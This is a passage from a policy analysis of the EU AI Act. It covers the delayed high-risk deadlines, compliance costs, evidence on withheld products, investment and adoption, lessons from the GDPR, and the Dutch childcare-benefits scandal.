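This is largely true of the Annex III duties. The provider of a hiring tool will have to do nearly the same things in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026, with somewhat simpler paperwork if it is small. It is less true of machinery makers, who will have to follow their own industry's law instead. The delay is a sensible remedy if companies could not comply because the standards were missing, provided that the standards arrive, but it only postpones the damage if the duties themselves are too heavy.

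In its press release on the May deal, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), the European Commission maintained that the amendment makes the Act easier for companies to follow without giving up its benefits, including safety and fundamental rights. Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE also considered the longer timetable reasonable, but questioned whether the Commission had an overall digital strategy. The Commission's defence holds for the long term, since most of the duties survive, but not for the period of the delay or for older systems that may never have to comply.

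### Companies that had already prepared

The Commission estimated that the later dates would save €68 million to €204 million a year, but they do little for a company that has already spent the money. Suppose the 20-person firm with the ranking tool had built its quality system in time for August 2026 and hired one full-time employee to maintain it. Renda and colleagues estimated that such an employee would cost €62,400 a year, so the firm would spend about €83,000 on that employee before the duties began, while a competitor that had ignored the deadline would spend nothing.

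Some of that money is still useful to the firm. Its bias tests help it comply with discrimination law, and some customers may prefer a well-documented tool. The delay also helps, because the firm built its quality system before EN 18286 existed. It can now compare the system with the standard and correct any differences before an inspector can act on them. Without the delay, it would have had to declare compliance in August 2026 and might then have had to redo part of the work in October.

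The damage to incentives could last longer. Companies that waited did better than those that prepared, and some will conclude that the next deadline may move too. Lawmakers wrote in the recitals that the Commission should have the necessary support ready in time to avoid further delays. Whether companies expect another delay will depend mostly on when the remaining standards are ready. MoFo's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's analysis of the 2025 proposal, reported the drafting committee's warning that the full set might not be available before December 2026. In October 2026 every standard except EN 18286 was still in development.

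Under the Commission's original plan, providers of Annex III systems would have had six months to comply after the Commission declared the support adequate, or less if it did so after early June 2027. To give them a full six months with the standards available, the Commission would have to cite the remaining standards in the Official Journal by 2 June 2027. EN 18286 took about four months to go from approval to citation. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to approve the others by about February 2027.

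## Has the Act held AI back in Europe?

There is little evidence so far that the AI Act has held AI back in Europe. Some products have arrived late or not at all, but companies have mostly blamed other EU laws. Europe also attracts far less AI investment than the United States, but that gap is older than the Act.

This is weak reassurance, because the high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027. Until then the Act can affect companies mainly through the bans, the transparency duties, the rules for general-purpose models and expectations about later rules. For example, an investor might avoid a start-up that makes hiring software because of duties it will face in two years. Such effects are hard to measure because nobody records the products that companies decide not to build.

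The bans stop some products, as lawmakers intended. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an article critical of the Act, points out that an AI teaching tool may not infer students' emotions and adapt to their frustration. If such tools work, this is a loss, but a smaller one than it sounds, because the ban covers only inferences from biometric data. An AI tutor may still slow down after a student gets five answers wrong.

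### Products withheld from Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, is the best evidence on delayed products. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each release in the EU and the UK with the American one, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

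| Compared with the US | EU | UK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay in getting the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days, for one model's web app | None |

The study counts 68 delays and non-releases, apparently the EU and UK cases combined. It tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power. The regulation was mostly data-protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything.

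The UK figures support that conclusion. The UK kept its version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) after leaving the EU, but it has no AI Act, so the Act is unlikely to have caused delays there. The difference between the UK and the EU is four percentage points, or about 15 releases. GovAI attributes this to EU regulators enforcing data-protection law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applies to language models.

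However, the data cover only ten months under the Act's rules for general-purpose models and end before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. Figueiredo (2026) reported for the news service MLex that the researchers warned enforcement could create barriers later.

GovAI also counted models, but many of the best-known complaints are about products built on them. Meta's chatbots reached WhatsApp and Instagram users in the EU 18 months later than in the US, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Google's AI Overviews, the written answers above its search results, arrived nine months late and at first in only eight member states.

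Different companies' delays have been blamed on different laws. In a review of delays up to November 2024, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked Meta's to the GDPR, Apple's to the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and OpenAI's to the AI Act. OpenAI's case is the clearest sign that the AI Act had an effect, but no part of the Act applied at the time, so any effect could only have come from the expectation of its rules. Fortune (2025) reported that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was unavailable at launch in the UK, where the Act does not apply, as well as in the EU, which again suggests a cause other than the Act.

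Companies may also blame whichever law they most want to change. Many European policymakers think American companies delay products to make a political point, according to CEPA, a US think tank. The companies say they are being prudent.

Apple's new voice assistant shows how hard it is to check such explanations. In June 2026 Apple announced that Siri AI would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU that autumn. The DMA requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals equal access, and Apple complained in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that it would have to let any assistant read users' messages and control their apps. It had offered an intermediary system that would give rivals safer access, phased in over 18 months.

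The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). Both accounts could be true, since introducing equal access slowly would amount to a temporary exemption from it.

The AI Act is not the obstacle in this case. Apple said it would offer Siri AI on Macs in the EU, and the AI Act does not distinguish between laptops and phones. The DMA does, because its duties apply only to platforms that the Commission has designated.

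The consumer group BEUC and the privacy group noyb question whether delays are necessarily bad. They told TechRepublic that AI developers should make products that protect customers' safety and privacy. GovAI did not try to separate delays that benefit users by fixing a serious privacy problem from those that don't, such as waiting for a regulator to answer a letter.

### Did the newest models reach Europe?

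GovAI found no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 that came late to the EU or the UK. The interruption that followed was caused by US export controls. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the US government barred foreigners from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model from everyone until 1 July.

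The restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, has fewer safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and US organisations regained access to it first. Euronews reported on 10 September 2026 that the EU had waited about three months for access (*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*). Mythos 5.1, also released in September, was again limited to US organisations at first, according to tbreak. GovAI suggests that American national-security policy may now be a greater barrier than European regulation.

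Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Anthropic has released two more public models since then. Fable 5.1 became generally available on 1 September. Fable 5.2 became available to all eligible users on 9 November, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026).

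Fable 5.2 was reported to be generally available even though the Commission was already questioning Anthropic about attacks by its AI agents, which suggests that fear of the Commission is not keeping the best models out of Europe. But that report is weaker evidence than GovAI's country-by-country comparison, which ends too early to include the autumn models from OpenAI and Google.

### Does investment go elsewhere?

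Europe gets much less AI investment than the US. Between 2013 and 2022, Germany invested $7 billion in AI and the US $250 billion, according to *An Analysis of European Data and AI Regulations for Automotive Organizations* (2024). Per person, the US invested about nine times as much. AI investment in the whole EU is 4% of the American level, according to an EU agency item cited in *Europe's AI Imperative* (2025).

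Most of the German figures date from before the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, so the Act can't have caused the original gap. The UK has a large gap too. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the US and $4.5 billion in the UK.

The Act could still have widened the gap, but a few large deals make the trend hard to interpret. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that exceptionally large deals made up about 73% of global AI investment by value. IT infrastructure seemed to take 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but most of that came from one combination of investor and country. In the EU's 27 member states, the share was 28%.

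Mistral alone raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply to it. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, provided €1.3 billion of that. A single deal of this size can make investors appear to be rushing into Europe one year and leaving the next.

The same study found that the EU figures did not rebound above their 2021 level. That fits the critics' fear, but 2021 was an exceptional year for venture capital almost everywhere because interest rates were close to zero. The study also examines a published index of AI activity, whose median across 27 countries was negative from 2021 to 2023, then rose to 6.80 in 2024 and 7.96 in 2025. The index was low while lawmakers were negotiating the Act and high once it was in force, but this pattern doesn't prove much for either critics or supporters.

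Several other causes could explain a lack of investment:

- *Capital markets.* European pension funds put relatively little money into start-ups, so a company that needs several hundred million euros often has to find it in America.
- *Energy prices.* The Draghi report found that EU companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which matters a great deal for data centres.
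- *Market fragmentation.* A start-up that expands from Lisbon to Helsinki meets different company, tax and employment laws, and usually another language.
- *Computing power.* Most of the largest data centres are in the US. The EU has a plan for "AI gigafactories" to train large models, which King & Spalding's *EU & UK AI Round-up* (2025) covers.

Comparing the EU with the US mixes all of these with the effects of regulation. A better test would compare start-ups within the EU, for example those that make hiring software with those that make AI for video games. Both groups pay the same electricity prices and approach the same investors, but only the first will have high-risk duties. If the first group's funding fell behind as December 2027 approached, that would be fairly good evidence of the Act's effect. Investors in the 2022 start-up survey predicted that they would shift their money in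 this way.

### Are European firms slower to use AI?

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, regularly asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use AI. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) gives the results:

| Year | Firms using AI | Stage of the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 7.7% | The Commission proposes it |
| 2023 | 8.1% | Negotiators reach a deal |
| 2024 | 13.5% | It enters into force |
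| 2025 | 20% | The bans and the rules for general-purpose models begin to apply |

AI adoption grew much faster after the Act was agreed than before. The obvious reason is that tools like ChatGPT had become good and cheap, and adoption might have grown faster still without the Act. But the figures make it unlikely that the law deterred most businesses from using AI.

AI use also differs too much between EU countries for the Act to explain, since the same regulation applies in all of them. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms used AI, compared with 5.2% of Romanian ones, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

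Regulation still matters to some firms. Markeviciute (2026) reports in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* that the main barriers to using AI in Eurostat's 2025 data were a lack of expertise, worries about data privacy and uncertainty about the law. The legal uncertainty could be about the AI Act, but it could equally be about copyright or the GDPR.

The critics' strongest figures come from ACT (The App Association), a lobby group for small technology firms. Regulation had delayed product development at nearly 60% of the small European technology companies it surveyed, compared with 44% of American ones, according to Jones (2025), in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. ACT also reports that more than a third of developers in the EU and UK had to remove or weaken features. Only half of start-ups there actively used AI, compared with nearly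 two-thirds in the US.

In the United States, which has no AI Act, 44% of firms report delays, so Europe's extra regulation accounts for at most about 16 percentage points of the European figure. The Act's share must be smaller, because the question was about regulation in general and the European group included British firms.

Six in ten of the European firms also said they got frontier models late. This figure and GovAI's 11% can both be right, because GovAI's is a share of releases, not firms. A firm that got one model late could truthfully report a delay even if it got the next nine on time.

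### Is research suffering?

There is the least evidence about the Act's effect on research. Wernick and Meding plausibly worry that university lawyers will advise against publishing, but they didn't count any withheld papers. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that European regulation tends to treat publishing a model trained on personal data as about as risky as publishing the data. If attackers can recover much less from the model than from the data, developers are protecting their models more than they need to, which makes training more expensive and models less accurate.

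This is a good reason to measure the privacy risk properly. But it mainly concerns data protection, and it doesn't show that any laboratory has given up a project because of the AI Act.

### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR is the closest precedent for the AI Act. Like the Act, it applies to companies outside the EU and sets fines as a share of worldwide turnover. Economists have been able to study its effects since it began to apply in May 2018.

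Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture-capital deals in the EU and the US before and after the GDPR took effect, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018). Relative to American start-ups, European ones got about 18% fewer deals a week and raised about 40% less in the average deal. These are large effects, but the data covered only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how the law worked.

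In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside suppliers by 15% for EU visitors in the week after the GDPR began to apply. These suppliers do jobs such as advertising and counting visitors. The websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of these changes had faded by the end of 2018, but not in advertising, where regulators were paying the most attention.

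*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, found a longer-lasting effect. About a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. Draghi has also said that the GDPR raised data costs for EU companies by 20% relative to American ones, as Silicon Continent notes.

The finding on concentration probably applies best to the AI Act. A website owner who doesn't understand a new law will feel safer with Google than with an unknown supplier. An employer choosing a CV-ranking tool in 2028 may prefer a large software company to a firm of 20 people for the same reason, even if the small firm's tool is fairer.

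The overall losses found in the GDPR studies are a weaker guide to the AI Act's effects. The GDPR affected nearly every app because nearly every app handles personal data, while the AI Act's heavy duties apply to a much shorter list of uses. The studies also count every app that disappeared as a loss, including any whose main purpose was to collect its users' contacts.

The timing of the GDPR's effect should worry the Act's defenders more. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and these economists measured the falls in investment from May 2018, when companies first had to comply. If the AI Act follows the same pattern, its effect on investment will appear around December 2027, and we can learn little about it from steady figures for 2025 and 2026.

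### Can rules increase the use of AI?

Surveys give some support to the Commission's argument that trust will increase demand for AI. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and 70% thought AI needed regulation.

But people who want regulation won't necessarily use more AI once they have it. In the same survey, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones, so trust evidently depends on much besides the law. Nobody has yet shown that the AI Act made anyone more willing to buy or use an AI product. Such an effect would be surprising, because most of the duties meant to build trust don't apply yet.

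GovAI's study is better evidence for a narrower claim, that *clear* rules help. Delays became less common over the years, although data-protection law stayed much the same. According to the study, one reason may be that regulators had explained how the law applied to language models, and another may be that the companies had become more commercial and hired more compliance staff. The UK had similar law, clarified it faster and saw fewer delays.

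That is an argument for good guidance more than for the Act itself, and much of the guidance on high-risk systems is late.

### The Dutch benefits scandal

The case for the Act also rests on harm it might prevent. The best-known European example is the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to score applications by their risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the program worked. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the program gave no reasons for its scores.

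The authority often treated small mistakes, such as a missing signature, as fraud. It then demanded that parents repay the whole benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. Tens of thousands of parents were affected, and many lost their savings, their homes or their jobs. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Under the AI Act, a program that helps decide who is eligible for benefits is high-risk. Its provider would have to test it for bias, which should have exposed its use of nationality. The tax authority would have to assess the program's effect on people's rights before using it, and staff would need enough information to question its scores. A parent could demand an explanation of its role in the decision.

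None of this would have changed the Dutch rule that a small mistake could cost a family the whole benefit, or stopped officials and judges from applying it, as they did for years. The program chose whom to investigate, and people made the decisions after that. So the Act might have made the selection fairer and perhaps exposed the problem sooner, but many families could still have been ruined.

Existing law also applied to the program. The Dutch data-protection authority found that the tax authority had used nationality in an illegal and discriminatory way, and fined it €2.75 million in December 2021, after families had already been harmed. The AI Act mainly adds a requirement to look for such problems before a system is used on anyone.

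Preventing even one scandal of this size would be worth a lot. Compensation has cost the Dutch state billions of euros, while the Commission's highest estimate of compliance costs across the EU was €500 million a year. But the comparison favours the Act only if its checks work in practice, and the Commission's estimate left out several costs.

The Act's protection will also be slow to take effect, because a similar program already in use may not have to comply until August 2030. Until then, the families it selects would have to rely mainly on data-protection and discrimination law, as the Dutch parents did, or show that the program amounts to social scoring, which the Act already bans.
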